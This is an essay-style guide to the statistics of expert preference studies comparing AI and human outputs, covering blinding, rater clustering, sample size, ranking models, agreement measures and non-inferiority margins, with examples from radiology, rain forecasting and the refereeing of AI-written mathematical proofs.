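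Assigning authorship labels at random can separate the effect of readers' beliefs about who wrote a text from the effect of the text itself. Most experiments of this kind have used lay readers, with mixed results. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants rated the same ChatGPT advice as less effective when told ChatGPT had written it than when told another online worker had. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) swapped the labels on literary passages. Readers chose the AI's passage 47.8% of the time with true labels and 61.5% of the time when it carried the human's name. But *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable effect of the label on 254 readers' average ratings of very short stories.

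There is less evidence about experts, and it is mixed. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with machine-learning expertise to judge three versions of research abstracts: the original, one written by an AI model and one edited by the model. They told half of the participants, chosen at random, which version was which and asked the others to guess. According to a summary in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* by Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), the participants who were told rated all three versions higher than those who had to guess, and most often chose the edited one.

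Knowing the source can change how experts edit, however. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), researchers edited abstracts for an imaginary conference. They made fewer changes when they knew that a human had written the abstract than when they did not know the source, but knowing that an AI had written it made little difference. In a study that counts corrections, as the MAIRA-X study did, revealing the source could therefore make the human reports look better than they are. A separate group of experts then accepted or rejected the edited abstracts without knowing their origin, and the origin made no difference to their decisions.

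Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether a statement about AI use, by itself, changes a human reviewer's rating of a paper. Their own experiment on AI reviewers would be a good model for one. They took 150 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and replaced only the section in which the authors describe their use of AI. All six AI reviewers gave the papers lower average ratings with a statement that AI had done all the work than with a statement that the authors had used no AI. Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference. Because the rest of each paper stayed the same, differences in quality cannot explain the lower ratings.

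In an ordinary preference study, researchers can include some pairs in which both texts are by humans or both are by AI, and tell the raters that such pairs exist. Raters who try to spot the AI text in each pair will then often have no single AI text to find. Researchers can also reveal the true sources for a random subset of cases and report how much the preference changes.

### Order, length and fluent prose

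Raters may favour the text they read first because it becomes the standard for the second, or the second because they remember it better. Shuffling the order keeps this from favouring one system, and researchers can also measure the effect. Suppose the AI's draft comes first in 100 pairs and second in another 100, and raters choose it 65 times when it comes first and 45 times when it comes second. The fair figure is the average, 55%, and coming first raises the draft's share about 10 points above that. If the AI's draft had always come first, the researchers would have reported 65%. With three texts, they can rotate the order so that each comes first, second and third equally often, as Akpinar and colleagues did. Researchers who shuffle the order seldom publish the separate shares, so little is known about the size of this effect among experts.

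A long report may seem thorough, or it may annoy a busy reader. The radiologists in the cancer-centre study disliked GPT-4.1's long impressions, and the Hanover evaluators rejected ChatGPT's long answers, but in both studies the texts also differed in other ways. To isolate the effect of length, the researchers would need to compare short and long versions with the same findings.

Fluent prose may create a *halo*, where one good quality makes a rater think better of the others. The Korean study helps check for this because its three radiologists scored clarity and accuracy separately. The table's last column gives the share of assessments in which a radiologist found an unacceptable error likely to matter for the patient.

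| Source | Median words | Clear language | Serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 5 | 78.1% | 13.9% |
| AIRead | 10 | 82.9% | 5.3% |
| MAIRA-2 | 19 | 78.4% | 24.5% |
| Lingshu | 32 | 88.0% | 43.0% |
| MedVersa | 46 | 88.4% | 25.9% |
| MedGemma | 275 | 69.7% | 16.8% |

Lingshu, a model from Alibaba, had nearly the best score for clarity and by far the worst for errors. The radiologists noticed its mistakes despite its good prose, though the prose may have made them a little more lenient. They could see the X-ray and were asked separately about errors. Raters who see only the text and are asked only which version is better have much less protection against being swayed by good writing. Researchers can test for this halo effect by inserting a serious error into a few fluent reports and counting how many raters catch it.

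### Local habits and loyalties

MedGemma scored low for clarity partly because of the one Korean rater who consistently marked down its long lists. On a panel of three, one person's taste can change the result substantially. If two raters had called 85% of the reports clear and the third only 39%, the average would have been the published 69.7%. Publishing each rater's scores shows how much one rater affects the average, and including raters from hospitals with different habits shows whether the result holds elsewhere.

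Local reporting habits may also have helped AIRead win. Its reports were closest in length to the Korean radiologists' own, and its developers had trained it partly on X-rays and reports from Korean hospitals. A panel used to longer reports might have favoured it less.

AIRead is made by Soombit.ai. According to the conflict-of-interest statement in the preprint of *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, the two senior authors are the company's chief technical officer and medical director, and both own shares. As a sensible precaution, a co-author with no ties to the company controlled the data and did the analysis. But all three raters were co-authors, including the one who did the analysis. People may rate a product more kindly if their colleagues or employer would profit from it, even if they would not profit themselves. This matters only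 if the raters can recognise the product, and they were not asked to guess a source in any of the study's four measures.

There is no direct evidence that loyalty affected the ratings. Checking reports against CT scans guards against loyalty better than a promise to be impartial does, and here it supports part of the result. AIRead's reports mentioned 77.8% of the cloudy areas in the lungs that CT confirmed, compared with 60.7% for the radiologists' reports. But AIRead also reported cloudy areas in 29.4% of patients who had none, compared with 14.9% for the radiologists.

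Where no such check exists, researchers should recruit raters who have no stake in any of the systems. Raters should also not judge their own work. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* avoided this by assigning each summary to clinicians who had written neither it nor the patient notes. If raters with ties to a system are unavoidable, researchers can have outsiders judge the same cases to see whether the two groups differ.

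### When style should count

One objection is that style is part of quality. A radiologist who says in five words what others say in fifty saves the next doctor time, and a study that evens out the lengths doesn't measure that benefit. Publishing the preference both raw and adjusted for length addresses this objection. In the invented study below, raters compare AI and human reports on 200 X-rays.

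| Length of the AI's report | Pairs | AI preferred |
|---|---|---|
| About the same as the human's | 60 | 30 (50%) |
| About one and a half times as long | 80 | 48 (60%) |
| About three times as long | 60 | 45 (75%) |
| All | 200 | 123 (61.5%) |

The raw preference for the AI is 61.5%, but when the reports are equally long it is 50%. If few pairs have equal lengths, the researchers can estimate the adjusted figure by fitting a curve to all of them:

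ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × ln(r)

p is the probability that a rater prefers the AI's report, and r is the length of the AI's report divided by the length of the human's. The number b measures how strongly the preference depends on length. When the lengths are equal, r is 1 and ln(r) is 0, so p depends only on a. In this example, a = 0 and b = 1 fit all three rows exactly, so the adjusted preference is 50%.

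A hospital that would use the system as it is should go by the raw figure, because its doctors will read the reports at their actual length. The adjusted figure is more relevant to a claim that the AI is better at reading X-rays, or to a buyer who can ask for shorter reports.

Adjusting for length can also remove credit that the AI deserves. If its reports are longer because they include correct findings that the radiologists missed, the adjustment discounts part of that advantage as wordiness. Counting the correct findings in each report would help to show whether this has happened. A more reliable method is to have the AI write a short and a long report for every X-ray and randomly assign one to each rater. Any difference in how often raters prefer the short and long versions is then due to what the AI added or left out to change the length.

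## How many experts and cases, and how to analyse the answers

A well-blinded, carefully worded study can still mislead by chance. Another 56 forecasters, or the same ones on other storms, would have given DGMR a slightly different share of first choices. The analysis has to estimate how different, which depends more on the number of people who answered than on the number of answers.

### From a share to an interval

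DGMR came first in 89% of 560 judgements on medium rain, ten from each forecaster. If the 560 judgements were independent, the standard error would be √(0.89 × 0.11 / 560), or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the 89%, which gives 86% to 92%. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. Ravuri and colleagues used a more exact formula and got the same interval after rounding.

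But a forecaster who dislikes the way DGMR fades heavy rain will dislike it on storm after storm, so her tenth answer adds less than a first answer from someone new. The *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if two answers from the same rater are no more alike than answers from two different raters, and 1 if each rater always gives the same answer. With m judgements per rater, the variance of the result grows by the *design effect*:

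design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten judgements from each expert and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 560 judgements then carry as much information as about 295 independent ones (560 / 1.9). The interval widens by a factor of √1.9, to 85–93%, which makes no practical difference to the DGMR result.

The design effect would matter in a closer contest. Suppose the same 56 forecasters had each compared only two systems, ten times, and preferred the new one 55% of the time. If the researchers treated the answers as independent, they would calculate an interval of 51% to 59% and report a significant preference. Accounting for the design effect widens the interval to 49% to 61%, so the forecasters may have no preference.

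Storms come in clusters too, and the 1,120 main trials in the DGMR study came from only 141 days. When Ravuri and colleagues tested their automatic metrics, they allowed for such clusters by treating whole weeks as the independent units and using every other week. Their test set had 66,851 radar sequences but only 26 of these weeks.

### Choosing the number of judgements

A study's *power* is its chance of finding a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. If experts really prefer the new system in a share p of untied pairs, the number of independent pairs needed is about

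n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

| True preference | Independent untied pairs | With a design effect of 1.9 | Raters, at ten pairs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 90 | 9 |
| 60% | 194 | 369 | 37 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,488 | 149 |

Halving the preference rate's distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. Ties also increase it, so if raters call 30% of pairs a tie, a study needs about 277 pairs to get the 194 untied ones.

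*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a simpler rule, in which the number of judgments needed for 90% power is 2.63 divided by the square of the preference's distance from 50%. Lee applied it to 34 pairs of AI models on Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 untied votes. In six of these pairs, the preference was within ten percentage points of 50%, and the typical pair among the six would have needed about 506 votes.

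Lee suggests estimating the expected preference from a pilot of 30 to 100 untied judgements. In his example, a pilot of 50 gives 56%, so the rule requires 731 judgements. That estimate is an unreliable basis for planning a study, because the interval around it runs from 42% to 70%. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, generally recommend starting from the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and I think they are right. If a hospital would change its software only for a preference of 60% or more, it should plan for 60%, whatever the pilot found.

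A pilot is more useful for finding unclear instructions and estimating how often raters will call a tie. It can also give a first estimate of ρ, though a poor one if it has only a few raters, so it is safest to calculate the sample size for several values of ρ. If each rater judges ten pairs, the number of pairs needed rises from 194 to 282 when ρ is 0.05, and to 544 when it is 0.2.

### Why more cases cannot replace more raters

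Recruiting a radiologist is much harder than pulling another hundred X-rays from the archive, so researchers may want to give a few experts many cases each. The table shows how this affects a study designed to detect a 60% preference when ρ is 0.1.

| Pairs per rater | Raters needed | Total judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 194 |
| 10 | 37 | 370 |
| 50 | 23 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 22 | 2,200 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 |

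The study needs at least 20 raters (194 × 0.1 = 19.4, rounded up) to reach 80% power, however many pairs each rater judges. Additional pairs help researchers measure these raters' preferences more precisely, but don't show how typical the raters are.

*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) works out this limit for trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment. For example, a breastfeeding trial with 20 teams of midwives in each arm needed 385 women per arm before any allowance for grouping. At the highest plausible ρ of 0.07, it would have needed at least 27 teams per arm (385 × 0.07 = 26.95), and recruiting more women could not have made up for having only 20. Similarly, an expert study needs more raters than the required number of independent judgements multiplied by ρ.

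*Pilot Retrospective Evaluation of an AI Chest X-ray Report Generator*, a small study by Nicolson, Cooper and colleagues, shows how severe the effect can be. It tested CXRMate-2, which drafts chest X-ray reports. Three consultant radiologists at a Brisbane hospital each compared the AI's report with a radiologist's report for the same 120 X-rays, without knowing which was which. In 43% of the 360 ratings, they preferred the AI report or had no preference.

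Each radiologist gave 120 ratings, so with ρ = 0.1 the design effect is 1 + 119 × 0.1 = 12.9. The 360 ratings then carry about as much information as 28 independent ones. The interval around 43% widens from 38–48% to about 25–61%, and even that assumes ρ is known. If the three radiologists had accepted 27%, 43% and 59% of the AI reports, an interval based only on those three rates would run from 3% to 83%.

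That matters to anyone who wants to know what other radiologists would think of the system. If the hospital only wants to know whether these three would accept it, differences between radiologists are irrelevant and the X-rays are the only sample. Each X-ray got three ratings, but the radiologists agreed only slightly more than chance, with a coefficient of 0.128. If we use that coefficient as a rough estimate of the correlation between ratings of the same X-ray, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.128, or about 1.26, and the interval is 37% to 49%. So the pilot is reasonable evidence that these three would prefer a colleague's report more than half of the time, and very weak evidence about radiologists elsewhere.

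The study can't support finer comparisons either. Acceptance was 46% for simple pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 33% for congestion, but the margin of error on that 13-point gap is about 20 points. The 120 X-rays covered eight findings, which left about 15 X-rays and 45 ratings for each. Nicolson and colleagues call the study a pilot and intend it to help determine the size of a larger one.

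Radiologists who test imaging equipment have long distinguished between the readers in a study and readers in general. Hillis and Schartz use an example in which radiologists look for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan. The outcome is the *area under the curve*, the probability that a reader rates a random patient with a tear as more suspicious than a random patient without one. To detect a difference of 0.05 that holds for radiologists in general, six radiologists would need to read 170 patients' scans and five would need to read 213. Three would not be enough even with 2,000 patients. If the claim covers only the five radiologists in the study, 126 patients are enough. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any claim about readers in general. In practice, panels are small. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator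 Characteristic Curve*, a review of 51 such studies, found a median of six readers.

### Separating raters from cases

The design effect is good enough for planning. Once the answers are in, researchers can estimate the influence of raters and cases instead of assuming it. The usual tool is a *mixed model*. For a preference between two systems, it can be as simple as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = overall preference + rater's leaning + case's leaning

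Here p is the probability that a particular rater prefers the new system on a particular case. The model treats the raters and cases as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. If the raters differ a lot, the interval around the overall preference widens.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) gives a worked example, although its raters were students of English and psychology, not professionals. Seven of them compared 20 pairs of short stories by two older OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and preferred GPT-5's story in 88 of 140 judgements (62.9%). The interval is 55% to 71% if the judgements are treated as independent, but 46% to 81% under the mixed model, about what 29 independent judgements would give. The wider interval includes 50%, so the preference for GPT-5 may be due to chance.

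Across the study's 18 analyses, the median variance was 0.38 for raters and 0.28 for story pairs. With a rater variance of 0.38, a reader one standard deviation more favourable to GPT-5 than average would choose its story about 65% of the time when typical readers are evenly split. The statistical model fixes the variance due to chance in a single answer at 3.29, so the raters' share of the total is 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.28 + 3.29), or about 0.10. That is close to the ρ assumed for the forecasters, though meteorologists ranking rain maps may well differ less than students judging fiction.

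Studies that use rating scales need a term for how much each rater favours the AI, which is easy to leave out. In *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026), three rheumatologists scored consent documents for 70 patients, one by an AI model and one by a physician for each patient. The statistical model allowed for differences between patients, texts and raters, and put the AI's advantage at 9.95 points, with a narrow interval of 9.36 to 10.54. But its rater term only allowed for one rheumatologist giving higher marks than another to everything, a difference that cancels out when each rater scores both kinds of text. Because the model had no term for raters differing in how much they favour the AI, the interval is best read as a result about these three people rather than rheumatologists in general. Preference studies avoid this problem because each answer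 is already a comparison, so the rater term captures how much each rater favours the AI.

Researchers can also resample. They draw raters at random from the panel, with repeats allowed, do the same with the cases, recalculate the share, and repeat this a few thousand times to see how much the share varies. When they draw a rater, they should include all of that rater's answers. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) ran simulations with and without tracking raters across conversations, using 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had all rated for safety. In comparisons with 5,000 ratings, the p-value for one measure was 0.045 with tracking and 0.019 without. For social media comments that raters had judged in batches of 20, keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed for a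 significant result on that measure from 500 to 2,500.

None of these methods works well with three raters. With a few dozen, the simplest analysis is often adequate. It averages one share per rater and bases the interval on how much the shares vary, and anyone can check it with a spreadsheet. But if the raters all judged the same few storms, the interval will leave out the uncertainty that comes from the storms.

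### Ranking three or more systems

With several systems, researchers often want to turn the paired comparisons into a single scale, as Thurstone did. The usual choice today is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each system a strength s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

In the invented study below, experts make 90 comparisons between each pair of three systems.

| Pair | Wins | Prediction with strengths A = 4, B = 2, C = 1 |
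|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 to 30 | 4 / 6 = 67% for A |
| B against C | 60 to 30 | 2 / 3 = 67% for B |
| A against C | 72 to 18 | 4 / 5 = 80% for A |

A beats B two to one and B beats C two to one, so the model predicts that A will beat C four to one, which matches the observed result. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so strengths of 40, 20 and 10 would give the same predictions. In general, a computer finds the strengths that make each system's predicted number of wins equal its actual number.

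The statistical model is most useful when some pairs were never compared directly. If one rain model beats PySTEPS in 90% of comparisons (nine to one) and another beats it in 80% (four to one), the first should beat the second nine to four, or 69% of the time. A common comparator can link separate studies in this way if their raters and storms are similar.

The model also assumes that preferences fit on a single scale, which they may not. Suppose A still beats B 60 to 30 and B still beats C 60 to 30, but C beats A 60 to 30. This could happen if experts compare accuracy in one pair and readability in another. Each system now has 90 wins, so the model rates all three as equal, although experts had a clear preference in every pair. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that forcing such circular preferences into the model can distort the ranking.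 With three or four systems, researchers can publish the table of wins next to the strengths.

Papers often report strengths on a scale like the one used for chess ratings. In *ProReviewer* (2026), a comparison of AI systems that write peer reviews, a tenfold difference in strength equals 400 points. On one criterion, TreeReview came first with 1158 points and ProReviewer second with 1149. That nine-point lead means an expected win rate of 51% for TreeReview, and the intervals around the two scores overlap almost completely, so the ranking is not a good reason to choose one system over the other.

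### What to do with ties

The basic Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties. Suppose experts prefer A in 40 of 100 pairs, prefer B in 20 and call 40 a tie. Researchers could truthfully report any of these figures.

| Treatment of ties | Share for A |
|---|---|
| Wins only | 40% |
| Half a win to each side | 60% |
| Ties dropped | 67% |
| Wins plus ties | 80% |

Dropping the ties and splitting them give almost equally strong evidence that experts favour A, because dropping them raises A's share but leaves only 60 pairs. The choice mainly affects how large A's advantage looks. Lee drops ties and describes the result as a best case for detecting a difference.

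Other models treat a tie as a third outcome. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes Davidson's version, which gives the two wins weights of s(A) and s(B) and a tie a weight of ν√(s(A) × s(B)). In the example, it reproduces the 40, 20 and 40 exactly when A is twice as strong as B and ν is about 1.41. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) explains an older model by Rao and Kupper, which assumes that a judge calls a tie when the difference falls below a threshold. It fits the same votes equally well but makes A only 1.63 times as strong as B, so researchers who publish strengths should say which model they used. Those with only two systems can skip the models and publish the three counts, from which a buyer can also see that A and B looked equally good in 40% of cases.

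### What agreement between raters means

Two raters who pick their answers by tossing coins will agree about half the time, so raw agreement needs correcting for chance. The best-known correction for two raters is *Cohen's kappa*. Suppose two radiologists each compare the same 100 pairs of reports.

| | Second prefers AI | Second prefers human | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prefers AI | 40 | 20 | 60 |
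| First prefers human | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| All | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 30 = 70 pairs. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose the AI in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of pairs and both the human in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so they would agree on 50%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4

*Fleiss' kappa* and *Krippendorff's alpha* extend the idea to larger panels.

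Now suppose each radiologist prefers the AI in 90 pairs, and that they agree on 84, choosing the AI in 82 and the human in two. Chance would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% agreement, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.11. They agree more often than before, yet kappa is much lower. With a system as popular as DGMR, an almost unanimous panel could easily have a kappa near zero, which is a good reason to publish the raw agreement as well.

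The scoring of ties can instead raise the coefficient. *Ideation Arena* (2026), in which researchers compared AI-written research ideas, reports an alpha of about 0.60 and raw agreement of 56.8% on overall quality, with ties counted as half votes. With two equally popular answers and no ties, 56.8% agreement would give a coefficient of only about 0.14. The 0.60 presumably depends on how the ties were scored, so comparing it with the 0.128 from the Brisbane pilot doesn't show which panel was better.

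Low agreement can reflect real differences in taste rather than careless rating. In the short-story study, alpha was 0.07, but each reader's tastes were steady and differed from the others'. Across all 60 story pairs, which also included two DeepSeek models, one reader chose the model trained to reason step by step 37% of the time and another chose it 80% of the time. If every reader had shared the panel's average preference of 55%, their individual shares would typically have varied from it by only about six points by chance. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that raters agreed more when they compared very different systems, but not when they compared the best ones. A single rater can also lower a panel's agreement. In *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* (2026), one of ten raters gave both systems the lowest scores, and agreement among the other nine was clearly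 better.

The overall share can be right even when agreement is low. If every expert prefers the AI's report in 60% of cases, but each in a different 60%, kappa can be zero and the 60% is still correct. But the researchers can't name the cases on which the AI is better, or rely on one expert's verdict about a particular report. In the Brisbane pilot, all three radiologists gave the same answer for 36% of the X-rays. If they had answered independently, each choosing each answer as often as the panel did overall, they would still have agreed on between 21% and 26%.

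Researchers can show each rater a few cases twice, some weeks apart, to distinguish differences in taste from carelessness. A rater who disagrees with her own earlier answers as often as she disagrees with her colleagues has no stable preference. *SciArena* (2025), a site where researchers vote on AI answers to scientific questions, checked 400 examples for raters' agreement with themselves and with each other.

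### When "no significant difference" is not parity

If experts prefer the AI in 46% of 50 independent judgements, the difference from 50% is far from significant. But the confidence interval runs from 32% to 60%, so experts may prefer the comparator by about two to one.

The *non-inferiority margin* is the shortfall that researchers agree beforehand to accept. The whole interval has to lie above parity minus this margin, so if parity is 50% and the margin is five points, the lower end has to be above 45%. When the systems really are equal and there are no ties, this takes about 785 independent judgements for 80% power, nearly the same number as detecting a 55% preference. A ten-point margin takes 196. Assuming that the new system is slightly better reduces the planned sample size, but leaves the study too small if the systems are actually equal. Hillis and Schartz give an example with a margin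 of 0.03 in which the planner also assumes that the new test is 0.02 better, which makes the gap 0.05. If the two tests are in fact equal, the gap is only 0.03, and the study needs nearly three times as much information.

The margin should be based on the consequences of the difference it allows, and people who will live with those consequences should agree on it before anyone sees the data. A five-point drop in preference is hard to judge because no one knows how it affects patients. An increase in serious errors is easier to judge. If a hospital reports 100,000 X-rays a year, a margin of one percentage point allows up to 1,000 more reports a year with a critical error, and the hospital can decide whether the time saved justifies that.

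The choice of margin can decide whether an AI passes as non-inferior. In the MAIRA-X study, critical errors were 1.6 percentage points more common in the AI's reports than in the originals, and working back from the published p-value gives an interval of roughly 0.5 to 2.7 points. The AI would pass with a margin of three points, even though it was significantly worse, but fail with a margin of one point. A researcher could therefore get either result by choosing the margin after seeing the interval.

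Xie and colleagues handled this well. They said that they had made no power calculation and that their sample was not meant to establish equivalence. They also reported errors separately from quality scores, and found that 27.1% of the higher-rated AI documents contained statements the patient's records didn't support, compared with none of the physicians' documents.

### What to publish

Before collecting answers, researchers should *preregister* the study by depositing a dated plan that they can't later change unnoticed. The plan should name one main outcome, the number of raters and cases, the treatment of ties, any margin and the analysis. The short-story study shows why the main outcome should be named in advance. It compared three pairs of models on six outcomes each. Five of the 18 intervals excluded 50%, none of them for overall preference, and chance alone would produce about one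 such interval. Someone free to choose the main outcome afterwards could have presented any of the five as the main result.

The plan should also specify when data collection will stop. If there is no real difference, a researcher who tests after every 50 judgements, and stops at the first significant result or at 500 judgements, will still find a difference almost one time in five.

Researchers should set the rule for exclusions in advance, such as removing anyone who spends less than ten seconds on most cases. Suppose nine raters each prefer the AI's report in 58% of cases and a tenth rater prefers it in 8%. The panel's average is 53% with the tenth rater and 58% without her. Once researchers have seen how her answers change the result, it is hard for them to decide fairly whether she misread the instructions. They should report both averages, the number of raters who dropped out and the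 number of cases removed.

The published account should describe how the researchers chose the experts and cases. In the review of 51 imaging studies, 11 did not describe the readers' experience, and of the 34 that selected cases by further criteria, such as difficulty, only 18 explained how. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of legal language, reports on a standard form how many evaluators there were, whether they were experts, whether they were paid and whether the researchers already knew them. The form also gives the study's power as 0.33, which means that a study of that size would miss the difference in question two times out of three. Few papers report their power. For grouped data, *The instructional modality used for contextual vertical integration of anatomy*, a teaching trial, is a good model. It states the group size (12), the assumed ρ (0.05) and the resulting design effect (1.55),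 which reduced the 396 students to an effective sample of 255.

The raw judgements are the most useful thing to release, in a file where each row gives one answer, the case, a code for the rater and the order of the outputs. Pandita and colleagues point out that datasets often lack rater codes that stay the same from case to case, and without them nobody can calculate a design effect. The codes need not reveal who the raters are. In the DGMR study, for example, only the study lead could link answers to forecasters. But colleagues might still recognise the raters on a panel of three from a named hospital, so researchers should ask for consent to publish before the study starts.

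Readers need to know who paid for the study, who supplied the systems, and whether anyone with a stake in the result chose the cases, did the analysis or could have stopped publication. A company can run a fair test of its own product, but if it could have withheld an unfavourable result, readers should ask how many other studies it ran.

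## Judging mathematical proofs

When experts compare proofs, it is better to ask them first whether each proof is correct, and only then which of the correct ones they like best. Two radiologists may both have a point when they disagree about which of two imperfect reports is better. Proofs leave less room for this, because a proof with a false step that nobody can repair proves nothing, however well it reads. Suppose a mathematician receives an elegant two-page proof that assumes what it should prove, and a clumsy twelve-page proof of the same theorem that is correct. If she only says which she prefers, we can't tell whether she was judging correctness or style.

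### When a wrong answer is still helpful

Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, asked for both kinds of judgement. They built a website, CheckMate, where people from undergraduates to mathematics professors worked on undergraduate-level theorems with a chatbot's help. Participants did not know which of three models (InstructGPT, ChatGPT or GPT-4) was answering. They gave each response separate scores from 0 to 6 for correctness and helpfulness, then ranked the models as assistants, with ties allowed. GPT-4 did best, but newer models have since replaced all three.

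The more lasting result is that scores for correctness and helpfulness usually rose and fell together across 261 interactions but sometimes diverged. One participant gave a GPT-4 response 2 for correctness, because it had several critical errors, but 4 for helpfulness, because it outlined a correct proof and named a theorem she could use. Some entirely correct responses scored only 3 for helpfulness, sometimes because they were too wordy.

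A participant who can repair a flawed response may be right to prefer it, but the same response could easily mislead someone who can't. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from preferences alone. For a finished proof, correctness has to come first, because other people will cite it without redoing the work.

### How First Proof's referees graded AI proofs

Proofs are hard to judge when nobody is assigned to grade them. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten problems from their own research in *First Proof* and kept their solutions secret for a short time. Anyone could try the problems with any AI system, and nobody verified how much of the work the system had done without human help. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers soon found some of the answers nearly impossible to check. The Sociable's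 *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI published its own attempts and, after hearing from experts, believed at least five held up. Because there was no formal grading, nobody was responsible for settling the attempts that remained in doubt.

For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists as referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of four systems had 24 hours to solve ten new problems without human help. Three of the systems were *harnesses*, programs that call an AI model many times and have it check its own work. Two or three referees read each answer, which was labelled with a random animal name such as Ocelot or Badger. The published report calls the systems A to D. The referees knew that all the answers came from AI. Any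 prejudice against AI could therefore have lowered every score, but it should not have favoured one system over another.

Referees could call an answer essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. To separate minor from major errors, they asked themselves whether they would trust another specialist to fix the problem without checking the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof had to receive at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. The editors then read the reports and gave each answer a single verdict. An answer passed if they judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

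| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | $3,186 |
| B: Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $4,799 |
| C: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $117 |
| D: Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil produced no answer to one problem because of a technical fault. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) ranked the UCLA system second and ChatGPT third, but the editors' verdicts don't support that order, because both systems passed the same five problems. ChatGPT cost about a fortieth as much as the UCLA system.

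Referees sometimes disagreed, but none of the disagreements that the editors describe affected whether an answer passed. On one of ProofCouncil's answers, one referee found the proof essentially flawless and another wanted minor revisions, and the editors chose minor revisions. Its answer to problem 8 was a harder case. The proof relied on a "fact" that it wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and they debated whether to reject the answer or ask for major revisions. The editors rejected it, but either verdict would have been a fail.

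Some errors took a specialist to find. In problem 5, ChatGPT's proof cited a theorem as if it held everywhere. The theorem holds only *almost* everywhere (with exceptions too rare to affect a probability), and the whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions.

A proof could pass even if a journal would reject it. Three systems solved problem 2 by adapting a published proof by the mathematician Richard Schwartz. ProofCouncil's version followed his paper line by line in places, even using the same labels, but didn't cite it. A journal would probably have rejected such a paper from a human author at once, but the mathematics was correct, so the verdict was "minor revisions".

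### What the scores say about AI today

The score of six out of ten does not estimate the share of research problems that AI can solve. With only ten problems, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 26% to 88% even if they were a random sample. They were also harder for AI than a random sample would be, because the contributors had tried them on several models beforehand and none of those models solved any. The organisers also tested only publicly available models. Scientific American reported that in the February round, companies' internal efforts had done far better than their public models.

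The score is also out of date. First Proof (2026) announced that in the third batch, in October, ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and every problem was solved by at least one system. Referees now scored correctness, exposition and the crediting of earlier work separately. A wrong answer could earn a negative score, while no answer earned zero, which gave systems an incentive not to waste referees' time. In the results listed in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Siege, an Anthropic system, declined five problems and solved three of the other five. Its 60% success rate on submitted answers was below the 70% of GPT-6 Astra, which answered all ten, so declining half the problems did not make Siege's answers more reliable than GPT-6 Astra's. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns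 against pooling the second and third batches into one success rate, because the problems and the scoring both changed.

AI has also gone well beyond problems with short, known solutions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists the year's main results. In July, AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing question in algebra, and in November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Also in November, a heavily AI-assisted proof showed that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time.

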